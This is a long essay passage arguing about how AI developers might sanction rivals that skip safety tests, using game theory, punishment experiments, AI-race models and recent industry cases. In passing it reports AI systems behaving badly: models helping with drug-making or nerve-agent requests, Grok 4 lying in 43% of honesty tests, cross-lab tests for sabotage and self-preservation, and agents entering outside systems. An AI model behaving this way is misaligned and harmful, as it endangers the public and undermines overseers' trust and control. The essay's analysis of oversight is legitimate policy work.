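Game theorists have found another way to make threats credible when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, explain that punishing has to be in the punishers' own interest, so they must expect to be punished themselves if they fail to punish. Suppose the other eight developers share research worth 4 units a year with the partner, and would stop sharing it for two years, starting next year, if the partner kept working with the tenth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the partner would lose about 6.8 units by continuing the project and only 5 by ending it, so it would end the project.

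But the eight may prefer to overlook the partner's lapse, so they need a reason to punish it, and so on indefinitely. Fudenberg and Maskin note that the punishments may have to get harsher at each level, which can be impossible when players discount the future. In some of their results, the group solves this problem by rewarding players who carry out a punishment.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that the whole hierarchy can be reduced to a short list. A group of *n* players needs only *n* + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player. Ten developers would need eleven:

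- In normal times, everyone tests and shares research.
- If the tenth skips its tests, everyone switches to the plan for punishing the tenth.
- If the partner keeps working with the tenth, everyone switches to the plan for punishing the partner.
- If a developer breaks the terms of its own punishment, its punishment starts again from the beginning.

The planned response to a given developer is the same whichever rule it breaks, so it faces the same response for failing to punish as for skipping the tests. Abreu proved that such simple schemes can sustain any behaviour that more complicated credible threats can.

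He calls the harshest set of credible punishments an *optimal penal code*. It is optimal for deterrence, but not necessarily ideal in Hooker's sense. If threats always work, nobody suffers the punishment, so its severity does no harm. The ideal code has to account for wrongful sanctions, so its penalties would be milder, but it could still adopt the idea that failing to respond to a breach is itself a breach.

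These results depend on strong assumptions. Players must see what the others have done, because if the partner could help the tenth in secret, the threat against the partner would fail. Players must also care enough about the future. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, cooperation is impossible until the discount factor reaches one half. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, found that players who don't care about the future always do whatever is best for them at the moment, which limits what the others can achieve. A developer that expects the AI race to end next year is close to being such a player.

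A known final round is also a problem, because cooperation can unravel backwards from it, as in Hodgson's argument. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a solution. If there is even a small chance that a player would prefer to punish, other players can gain by maintaining a reputation for that preference. A few managers known to act on principle might therefore make the threats of less principled managers more believable.

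Even when all the assumptions hold, the theory shows only that a threat can be credible. As Benoît and Krishna (1996) explain, if the future matters enough to the players, almost any outcome can be stable. That includes one in which every developer skips its tests and nobody responds. A shared moral code could help developers settle on a better outcome, but game theory alone doesn't show that they will.

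### Does the rule collapse into case-by-case judgement?

Critics of rule consequentialism have long argued that it ends up requiring the same acts as act consequentialism. They say that if we choose rules for their results, we should add an exception wherever breaking the rule would do more good than following it. Ending the project after the release loses 17 units and prevents nothing. So the rule "end the project after a breach" seems worse than "end the project after a breach, unless ending it would do no good", which has the developer decide case by case.

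Hooker and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give the usual reply, which is that allowing exceptions causes three problems. First, people are tempted to decide that an exception applies whenever that suits them. The partner stands to lose 5 units, so it is a poor judge of whether ending the project is pointless. Second, exceptions make people less sure how others will behave. Third, a rule with many exceptions is harder to teach.

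The point about assurance is stronger for sanctions than for a rule such as "don't steal". If people stole only when stealing really did more good, each theft would at least do some good in itself. But the exception for pointless sanctions ruins the threat even if everyone applies it without bias or error. The tenth developer knows the exception will apply as soon as its model is released, so it skips the tests. The total is then −13, instead of 17 under the strict rule.

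This comparison assumes that the strict rule would deter the tenth developer. If the tenth would skip its tests no matter what, the strict rule yields −30, because the partner ends the project without changing what the tenth does. The strict rule still has the higher expected value as long as the chance of facing such a rival is below about 64%. The exception may therefore be the better rule against a developer that sincerely thinks the tests are worthless.

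The rest of the reply is weaker for AI developers than for a whole society. Ten companies with legal departments can learn a rule that would be too complicated to teach to every child. They may have good information about what a sanction would achieve, and they could reduce the temptation by letting a neutral panel decide when an exception applies. A pointless sanction can also do a lot of damage, for example by ending useful safety research. And with so few companies, there may never be another breach to deter. The point about assurance still holds, and good information strengthens it, because a well-informed rival can predict when its partner will back down.

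A code can still fairly safely spare accidents and allow cooperation to resume once the offender makes amends, because neither exception rewards a deliberate breach. An exception for models that have already been released would defeat the sanction's purpose, because a developer could qualify for it by committing the breach.

The exception for disasters lies somewhere in between. If the released model has a dangerous flaw that the partner's engineers know how to fix, the partner should help fix it. But a rival could make its safety work depend on the joint project so that ending the project would always look disastrous. The partner can reduce this risk by supplying the urgent fix and ending the rest of the project.

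Critics may object that a rule that avoids collapse in this way is incoherent, because it exists to produce good results and the partner knows that following it will make things worse. Hooker replies that a rule consequentialist's basic aim can be to act in ways she could defend impartially, rather than to maximise the good. She can believe that this means following the rules with the best expected results. This clears the partner of inconsistency, but someone who cares only about results will still see no reason to give up 17 units. A rule consequentialist has to accept that a readiness to punish, which deters most rivals, will sometimes lead to punishing a rival uselessly when it has failed to deter them.

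So if the partner gave clear warning and can prove that the tenth developer skipped its tests deliberately, it should end the project even though the model is already out. It should also offer to restart the project when the tenth developer makes amends. The case for ending the project is much weaker if the partner never gave a warning. A sanction that nobody expected can't have discouraged the breach, so only its effect on later breaches could justify it.

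## Who should respond and who bears the cost

In the two-stage example, only the partner could respond to the breach. Usually several developers could respond, and each would prefer that another did. Suppose a single sanction is enough to stop the tenth developer's next breach, and that whoever imposes it loses 5 units. Stopping the breach saves 30 units overall, so the sanction is worth imposing. But suppose that, of the 40 units of harm a breach does to others, each of the nine rivals bears only 2 and the public bears the other 22. A developer that imposes the sanction loses 5 units to save itself 2, so it does better to run its own tests and wait for someone else to act. This is *second-order free riding*, in which a developer follows the primary rule but leaves sanctioning to others.

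Even if the nine bore all the harm, each one's share would be about 4.4 units, still less than 5. But if they split the burden of the sanction equally, each would give up about 0.6 units to save 2.

Competition can create the opposite problem by making sanctions profitable. If the firm imposing the sanction also gains customers worth 4 units, it comes out 1 unit ahead when the rival is guilty and 1 unit behind when the rival is innocent. If the customers are worth 7 units, it gains in both cases. So a code for competing firms has to get someone to act when sanctions are unprofitable and restrain firms when sanctions are profitable.

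### Four ways to assign the task

The code could require every developer to respond, require only the one best placed to do so, permit anyone to respond, or give the job to a body that the developers fund. To compare these options, suppose that the best-placed developer can impose the sanction for 3 units instead of 5, and that the body needs 9 units a year.

| Rule | Burden of stopping one breach | Who bears it | Risk of mob punishment |
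|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must respond | 45 | All nine | High |
| The best placed must respond | 3 | One developer, perhaps the same one each time | Low |
| Anyone may respond | Anything from 0 to 45 | Volunteers | Depends on who volunteers |
| A paid body responds | 9 a year | All who pay dues | Low |

If all nine have a duty to sanction, each loses 5 units, and their total loss is greater than the loss from the breach, even though a universal duty looks fair. The target loses 180 units from nine sanctions of 20, even if one would be enough to deter. If the accusation is false, the whole industry makes the same mistake at once. A universal duty therefore suits responses that demand little, such as answering questions about what one knows, and responses that work only if everyone joins, such as withholding research that the violator could get from any of the nine.

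Assigning the duty to the best-placed developer, most obviously the one with the closest ties to the violator or the best evidence, avoids this duplication. But it also gives developers a reason to avoid close ties and not to look for evidence, and each can say that another is better placed. The code can reduce these excuses by fixing an order of responsibility in advance, for example by the size of each developer's contracts with the violator. It can also require the other developers to reimburse the one that acts.

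A rule that merely permits developers to respond is the easiest to teach, but perhaps none will. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit by criticizing a rival publicly, one critic is enough, and each developer avoids losing 2 units if someone speaks. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*. If all nine developers reason alike and none can tell what the others will do, each stays silent about 92% of the time, and there is a 46% chance that nobody speaks. With only two developers, the chance would be 25%. The firms most eager to use the permission may also be the ones that profit from a rival's troubles, whether or not the rival is guilty.

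A paid body can apply one standard of proof and choose one sanction. It needs its 9 units even in quiet years, so on these figures it must prevent more than three breaches a decade to be worthwhile. Developers can free ride by not paying their dues, but non-payment is much easier to prove than a failure to sanction. The dues also don't have to come only from developers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists governments, philanthropists and consumers among those who could create economic incentives for safety. It is fair for the public to help pay, since it bears more than half the harm in this example.

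The body may also neglect its job. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) treats regulators, like developers and users, as players with their own interests. When language models played these roles, both developers and regulators tended to defect when trust was conditional. This is weak evidence about human officials, but the worry is reasonable, and a sensible code would require the body to publish its decisions.

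A different objection to delegation comes from John Rawls's idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, argues that members of such a scheme are accountable to each other, so each has the standing to demand that the rest follow its rules. If they answer only to a central authority, they are coordinating rather than cooperating. He compares a firm whose workers answer to one another with one whose workers answer only to management. Yet May lets the workers in the first firm set up a hierarchy for efficiency, so his view also implies that developers could delegate sanctions, as long as each keeps the right to object to a breach. A rule consequentialist would defend that right by its results, since outside complaints help keep the sanctioning body honest.

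### How much the code can demand

If some developers refuse to do their part, must the others do more? Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case of Peter Singer's in which ten children are drowning and ten adults stand on the shore, each able to save all the children. Nine adults walk away. On one view, the adult who stays must save all ten children, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had blocked the others' path. On the *fair share* view, which Liam Murphy defends for duties to help others, she has to save only one.

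The obvious complaint against the first view is that it makes conscientious people bear the burden of other people's failings. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that Murphy's view has to fix everyone's share at some moment, and that any choice of moment is arbitrary. For example, if the adults arrive at the pond one by one, there is no principled reason to count them at one moment rather than another.

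Rule consequentialists can ask instead which rule would be best to teach. A rule that makes willing developers take up all the slack lets the rest refuse and still enjoy the benefits, while under a rule that requires only fair shares, a single refusal may defeat the response. A compromise is to require each developer to take up slack up to a limit. With a limit of 2 units each, any three developers can contribute the 5 units needed for a sanction, so the response can still go ahead if six refuse. The developers that contributed can then seek reimbursement from those that refused.

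Raising the limit to 5 units would let one developer act alone. Suppose that in one case out of ten, only one or two developers are willing to act. The higher limit would save a net 25 units in each of those cases, or an average of 2.5 per breach. If teaching the more demanding rule adds a burden of more than 2.5 units per breach, the code should keep the lower limit. It should also cap what a developer gives up over several years, because a firm that makes sacrifices for every sanction will fall behind less scrupulous rivals.

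### Axelrod's simulation

Another remedy for second-order free riding is to punish those who fail to punish. Abreu's penal code, discussed earlier, shows that calculating players can sustain such a scheme. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether one would also arise among players who copy successful strategies. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulation and ran it for much longer.

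The simulation has 20 players. A player who breaks the norm gains 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the breach, and anyone who does may give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender. Players differ in how readily they break the norm (boldness) and how readily they punish (vengefulness). After every four rounds, successful players leave more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

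Under these rules the norm almost always collapses, because vengeful players lose points by punishing, while lenient ones benefit without punishing. Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, which let players also give up 2 points to take 9 from anyone they saw ignoring a breach. The norm took hold in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times, for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was still in place in nearly every run, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When players are timid, they break the norm only when hardly anyone can see. A player who sees a violation and doesn't punish it is therefore unlikely to be caught. Lenient players avoid the losses that come with punishing, so leniency spreads. Once enough players are lenient, bold players again do better by breaking the norm.

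The early success also depended on extreme penalties. In one round, a player could gain at most 3 points by breaking the norm, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided the stakes of punishing non-punishers by ten. It survived in almost all runs when they raised the reward for breaking it to 10 points, because more frequent breaches gave players more chances to catch non-punishers. In every version, a single trait governs punishment of both norm-breakers and non-punishers. If the two could vary separately, players could punish norm-breakers but leave others to punish the non-punishers, and the free-rider problem would return.

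The simulation suggests that a long period without violations is dangerous, because developers could lose their readiness to respond without anyone noticing. The comparison is imperfect, since the simulated players copy their neighbours at random, while managers at ten real companies can see a problem coming. A paid body that makes routine checks is less likely to lose its readiness, because its staff have work to do even when nobody breaks the rules.

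### What people do in experiments

People are more willing to punish than the free-riding argument predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter found that many people who contributed to a common pot were willing to punish those who did not, even when punishing cost them money and would bring them no material benefit. In their 2002 study, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, 240 students played in groups of four whose members changed every round, so nobody could profit later from having punished. About 84% punished at least once. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

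Later experiments confirmed that people will pay to punish, but found that the benefits vary widely between societies. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same kind of game with 16 comparable groups around the world. According to the journalist's account *Human Nature the World Over? Not So Fast*, the most cooperative group contributed 90% of its chips on average and the least cooperative 29%. People in some places punished only low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors just as much. This *antisocial punishment* was sometimes strong enough to cancel the benefits of punishment. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, students in places such as Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich soon learned to gain from mutual investment, while many in places such as Muscat,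 Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to penalise people more generous than themselves.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the power to punish benefits a group only if the group already has strong norms of cooperation. The behaviour also occurs outside student samples. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich and colleagues, 2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations and found that people in several of them were willing to punish others for being too generous.

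Punishers may also end up worse off. Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak reported in 2008 that players of a repeated game cooperated more when they could pay to punish, but did not earn more on average. The players who earned the most tended to punish the least. This link between punishing and earning less is a correlation, and some heavy punishers may have earned little because they met uncooperative partners. Still, it fits the worry that a code relying on volunteers will wear them out.

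In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people punish in laboratories, but found no good evidence that the small societies anthropologists study sustain cooperation through punishment that leaves the individual punisher worse off. Outside the laboratory, he argued, communities usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and keep the burden on each punisher small. The patrols in Ostrom's Japanese villages are an example. If Guala is right, the experiments show that people have a motive to punish, but a moral code should not rely on that motive alone to sustain cooperation.

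### Sanctions in a model of an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions between AI developers. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 units. In each round, a developer either pays 1 unit for safety precautions and moves one step, or skips them and moves 1.5 steps. The two split 4 units of revenue each round in proportion to their speed. A race takes 100 steps on average. If the winner has skipped precautions throughout, it loses everything with probability *r*.

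The prize is so large that the other amounts hardly matter. A developer's average payoff per round is then roughly as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150(1 − *r*) | 75(1 − *r*) |

Unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth more per round to them. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 75(1 − *r*), or *r* is above one third. But developers in the model copy whichever approach does better, and against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, unsafe development does better if 225(1 − *r*) is more than 50, or *r* is below about 78%. Between one third and 78%, developers end up in a race that leaves them all worse off. Above 78% they choose safety without any sanctions, and below one third they all do better by taking the risk.

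Han and colleagues add a developer that is always safe and sanctions an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The sanction slows both developers. If it slows each by at least 1.5 steps a round, neither ever finishes, and sanctioning is better than unsafe development wherever *r* is above one third. If it slows each by 1.125 steps, sanctioning is better only when *r* is above about 56%.

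Sanctions that do little harm to the developer imposing them and a lot to the target work better still, but they also suppress unsafe development when *r* is below one third. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because the developers would have gained by taking the risk. Rewards avoid this problem. In another version of the model, a safe developer can speed up a safe rival by slowing itself down. This helps only if the reward speeds up the rival more than it slows the giver. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any always do better than the givers, which is second-order free riding again. Han and colleagues recommend rewards over sanctions when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions over rewards when the risk is clearly high.

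Two features of the model limit this advice. First, a safe developer moves only one step a round, so imposing a sanction that slows it by 1.125 steps stops it completely. Second, sanctioners spread in the model because they do well when they meet each other and other developers copy them. In a single race among ten companies, a firm that stopped would lose. The findings therefore give more support to sanctions that slow the sanctioner a little than to sanctions that slow it a lot.

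The case against over-regulation also rests only on the developers' own payoffs. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also took the equivalent of 100 units a round from outsiders for each unsafe developer, safe development would be better overall whenever *r* was above one seventh. Much of what is classed as over-regulation in the model would then be sensible caution.

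### Sanctions only for broken promises

The risk of a new technology is hard to estimate in advance, so Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a scheme that doesn't require an estimate. Before the race, each developer may offer to commit to safety. If both offer, the commitment binds them, and a developer that breaks it faces a sanction from its rival or an outside institution. A developer that declines to commit can take risks openly without being punished.

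The model has five kinds of developers. Two commit and keep their word, but one of these punishes cheats while the other leaves that to its partners. A third kind commits and cheats. The last two never commit, and one is safe while the other is unsafe. When the risk is low, the unsafe developers that never commit prevail. At intermediate risk, the developers that punish cheats prevail, and at high risk most developers are safe without committing. In each case, the outcome is the best one for the developers as a group. Sanctions by an institution give similar results, and no developer has to pay for them. If the sanctions are weak, however, some developers commit and then cheat.

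The pressure to commit comes partly from willing developers skipping precautions themselves when the other side won't commit. A rule consequentialist would consider this a poor response when the danger falls on the public, as in the ten-developer example. But Han, Lenaerts and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where willing developers take precautions regardless.

A more serious problem is that the scheme exempts anyone who refuses to sign. That is reasonable for mere conventions and for risks only to a developer's own money, but not for the duty to protect the public, which developers have whether or not they sign. Commitments can still help with that duty by settling in advance what counts as a breach and who will respond to it.

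In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The paper's model suggests that one firm can do little alone. In its scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a common rule would extend that to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The figures rest on assumed risks, but they give a reason to share the burden of restraint among labs rather than leave it to the most conscientious one.

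### From students and models to rival companies

The most direct experiment on an AI race so far, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), did not include sanctions. Its 338 participants played in pairs, choosing in each round between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Players were more likely to choose the risky kind if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analysis and need to be replicated, but they suggest that when people cannot sanction a breach, they tend to copy it, which also spares them the burden of imposing a sanction.

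Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the threat to race if a rival does can restrain both. In their model, two firms may hold back because each knows that if it races, the other will too, and racing exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is great enough, this restraint can last without a regulator, though it is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. Because a firm benefits commercially from matching a rival's speed, the threat is less prone to second-order free riding than a boycott is. But carrying it out endangers everyone else, so the ideal code should not rely on it.

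Several differences between laboratory experiments and the AI industry favour peer sanctions. There are few developers, they deal with each other for years, and each can usually tell whether another has joined in a public response. Other differences make peer sanctions more dangerous. Students in these games gained nothing material from punishing, while a developer may win customers by hurting a rival. Firms can also retaliate on a scale that students can't. And companies act through boards and lawyers, so a manager's anger at a cheat may lead to nothing, or may become an excuse for an attack the company already wanted to make.

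When there are only a few rivals, it is probably best to combine several ways of assigning responsibility. Every developer should have the duties that demand little, such as answering investigators' questions, paying dues, and refusing to supply a violator with what another developer has justifiably withdrawn. Anyone may object publicly to a breach that meets the standard of proof. A paid body should decide on expensive sanctions, within whatever limits antitrust law sets on joint action. Until such a body exists, the duty falls on the developer best placed to act, up to a fixed limit, and the others owe it their share of the expense.

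## Criticising a rival in public

If the code lets anyone object publicly to a breach, it should also set out what a fair objection involves. Unlike a fine, a developer's criticism harms a rival only if other people listen to it.

### How criticism hurts its target

Public criticism may lead a rival's customers to go elsewhere. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build on Grok, and pointed out that the model came without a safety report. Employees may leave, or use the criticism in arguments with their managers. Regulators may look into a company they would otherwise have ignored.

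Investors may also back out, but one recent attempt to warn them had little visible effect. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement also accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The company still raised more than $81 billion, a record for a share offering, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement may have lowered the price a little, and investors had only one day to react to it.

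Suppose all these losses come to 6 units. The tenth developer gains 10 by skipping its tests, so criticism won't stop it. But a developer that ran the tests and withheld the results might gain only 2, and it can expect criticism almost every time because anyone can see that a report is missing. Criticism should therefore work best on breaches that are easy to see and that a developer gives up little to correct.

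Criticism also causes less net loss than some other sanctions. If it leads a customer to switch to a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the target loses, whereas ending research sharing hurts both sides. The drawback is that the critic may be the competitor that gains.

Criticising a rival in public can be worthwhile even if the rival ignores it, because other developers hear it too. If nobody objects when one of ten developers releases an untested model, the other nine may conclude that the norm has lapsed and stop testing their own. A public objection shows each of them that someone still takes the norm seriously, and each knows that the others have heard the objection.

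### What a fair critic has to do

A developer should still query the rival privately first. If that fails, criticism is the natural first public step. One developer can do it alone, at a loss of perhaps 1 unit, and on the earlier figures it requires a 50% chance of guilt, which is less than harsher sanctions require. Preventing a breach saves 30 units. So when the target's losses are mostly other firms' gains, criticism does more good than harm if it raises the chance of preventing one breach by just over 3 percentage points.

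The critic can also take a mistaken charge back, though a retraction rarely reaches everyone who heard the charge. To limit the damage, the code should require the critic to

- name the norm that the rival broke;
- give evidence that outsiders can check for themselves;
- ask the rival for an explanation first, unless the danger is urgent;
- apply the same test to itself and publish the result;
- acknowledge it publicly when the rival repairs the breach.

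Critics are most likely to neglect acknowledging that a rival has repaired a breach, because a repaired breach is no longer news. But as with any sanction, the rival has little reason to repair the breach if the criticism will continue regardless.

### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a *system card* or *model card* that describes its abilities, its dangers and the tests they ran. xAI released Grok 4 without one. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible".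 According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he added that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor.

Both wrote on X as individuals. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* also attributes the criticism to researchers, and neither company seems to have issued its own statement.

Marks appealed to industry practice, but he could have cited a firmer norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Anyone could see that xAI had published no card, but that didn't show it had skipped the tests. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would appear.

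xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, about six weeks after the model. It reported that Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% on a test of virology troubleshooting, where human experts score 22%, and that xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. The results did call for safeguards, so Marks had asked the right question. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at release, and found that it still answered a direct request about making a nerve agent in the week after the card appeared.

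AI Lab Watch had other complaints. xAI's new safety framework, published alongside the card, treated the risk of losing control of a model as acceptable if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test, and Grok 4 lied in 43%. Within two days, xAI also edited the card, without announcing the change, to remove the name of the British government institute that had tested the model.

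The criticism may have helped get xAI to publish the card, but there are other explanations. In a draft of its safety framework, xAI had promised an update within three months, and by August six months had passed. On 31 July, xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The EU rules behind that code took effect on 2 August, though IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that enforcement would begin only a year later. The card mentions customers in the EU. xAI was also recovering from a scandal in which an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler. All of this happened within a few weeks, so no one can say how much the criticism from rivals' researchers contributed.

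There is better evidence that xAI responded quickly to an outside tester. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) described tests from 10 and 11 July. It reported that xAI had added crude keyword filters by 15 July, but they didn't block any of the methods in the post.

xAI kept publishing cards. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company reported tests it had run before release, and it revised xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) within five days to correct some results. Its wider safety record did not improve in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave xAI a D in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and an F in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators in between. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if criticism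 can get a company to publish a report but has much less effect on expensive things such as building a safety team.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. The companies used simulated scenarios to look for misuse, flattery, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation.

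Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI thus agreed to let a competitor publish unflattering findings about its products. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* explains that both companies hoped the comparison would help businesses choose models.

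Neither company had broken a rule, so this was not a sanction. But it met two of the conditions for fair criticism almost automatically, because each company had evidence from its own tests and faced the other's scrutiny. Marks and Barak, by contrast, had only xAI's silence as evidence.

Mutual testing has weaknesses. A company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and two companies that test each other have a reason to go easy on each other. OpenAI also said its tests looked for undesirable tendencies and did not try to model full threats, and Anthropic called the science behind such tests immature. A third party that chose the tests and published all the results would remove much of the temptation to be lenient.

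### Two accusations from Europe

In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, the chief executive of Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety. The EU has chosen Domyn to build an open-source frontier model, and Domyn sells companies AI systems that they own and control. Sharka argues in VandeHei (2026), *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that AI has stopped improving, that labs train their models to behave alarmingly, and that talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares. The two companies reply that their fears come from private tests of models he has never seen.

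Sharka relies on his years of building such systems. That experience might justify doubts about the warnings, but an accusation of lying requires evidence that the companies don't believe what they say. His claim that progress has stopped fits badly with the Future of Life Institute's account of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. But the companies' reply is no easier to check. If they want outsiders to take their warnings seriously, they should let an independent tester see the results.

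A day later Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, made a narrower charge. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He wanted companies to get better at containing and monitoring their agents. His criticism is stronger than Sharka's because the incidents of agents entering outside systems were already public.

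Neither executive named a rule that the companies had broken. They could have, because the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Domyn, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories.

### May a developer with its own breaches criticise?

An obvious reply to Mensch's remark is that Mistral is in a poor position to accuse anyone else of negligence, because it came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index and has published no full safety framework.

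Philosophers call the entitlement to blame someone *standing*, and many think hypocrites lack it. G. A. Cohen, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), pointed out that people can deflect a criticism without denying it by replying that the critic did the same thing or was complicit in the wrong. R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), argues that hypocrites treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that someone who blames others for faults they excuse in themselves rejects the impartiality that gives people a right to blame, and so forfeits that right. Macalester Bell disagrees in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), arguing that hypocrisy is a fault in the critic but that a hypocrite's blame can still be apt and do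 some good.

Linda Radzik's *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020) is about the sanctions that ordinary people impose, such as telling someone off, boycotting a business or shaming a wrongdoer online. She argues that their proper aim is to press wrongdoers to make amends, and that the people who impose them need authority as well as a good reason. If she is right about the aim, critics should ask for something the target can do, and stop once the target has done it. Developers have a better claim to that authority than most strangers, because they live with the risks a careless rival creates and depend on the same public trust.

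A rule consequentialist decides who has standing to criticise by asking which rule on the matter would do the most good. Suppose only developers with a clean record may criticise, and each of the accused developer's nine rivals has an independent 90% chance of a comparable lapse. There is then a 39% chance that none of the nine may object. If the chance of a lapse is 50%, that figure falls to 0.2%. A ban on hypocritical criticism would thus silence critics mainly where breaches are common, which is where critics are most needed. It would also encourage an accused developer to search for its critics' old mistakes instead of answering the charge.

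A consequentialist still has a reason to mind hypocrisy. When a developer objects to a breach that it also commits, listeners may decide that no one takes the rule seriously and that rivals only use it to attack each other. The best code would therefore let a developer that has committed breaches criticise others, provided it admits its own and has begun to repair them. A rival could not excuse its breach by replying "you do it too", though the reply would count as a report of a second breach.

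Under this rule, Marks and Barak were entitled to speak. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying cards. Marks conceded that the leading labs' release practices had problems. Mensch could also have made his charge fairly if he had said what Mistral was doing to contain its own agents and when it would publish a framework.

### When critics gain from what they say

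Even a critic with a clean record may have a commercial motive. Domyn's business benefits if people distrust OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies may benefit from their own warnings about AI safety. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts suggest that the two companies are seeking public favour and want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

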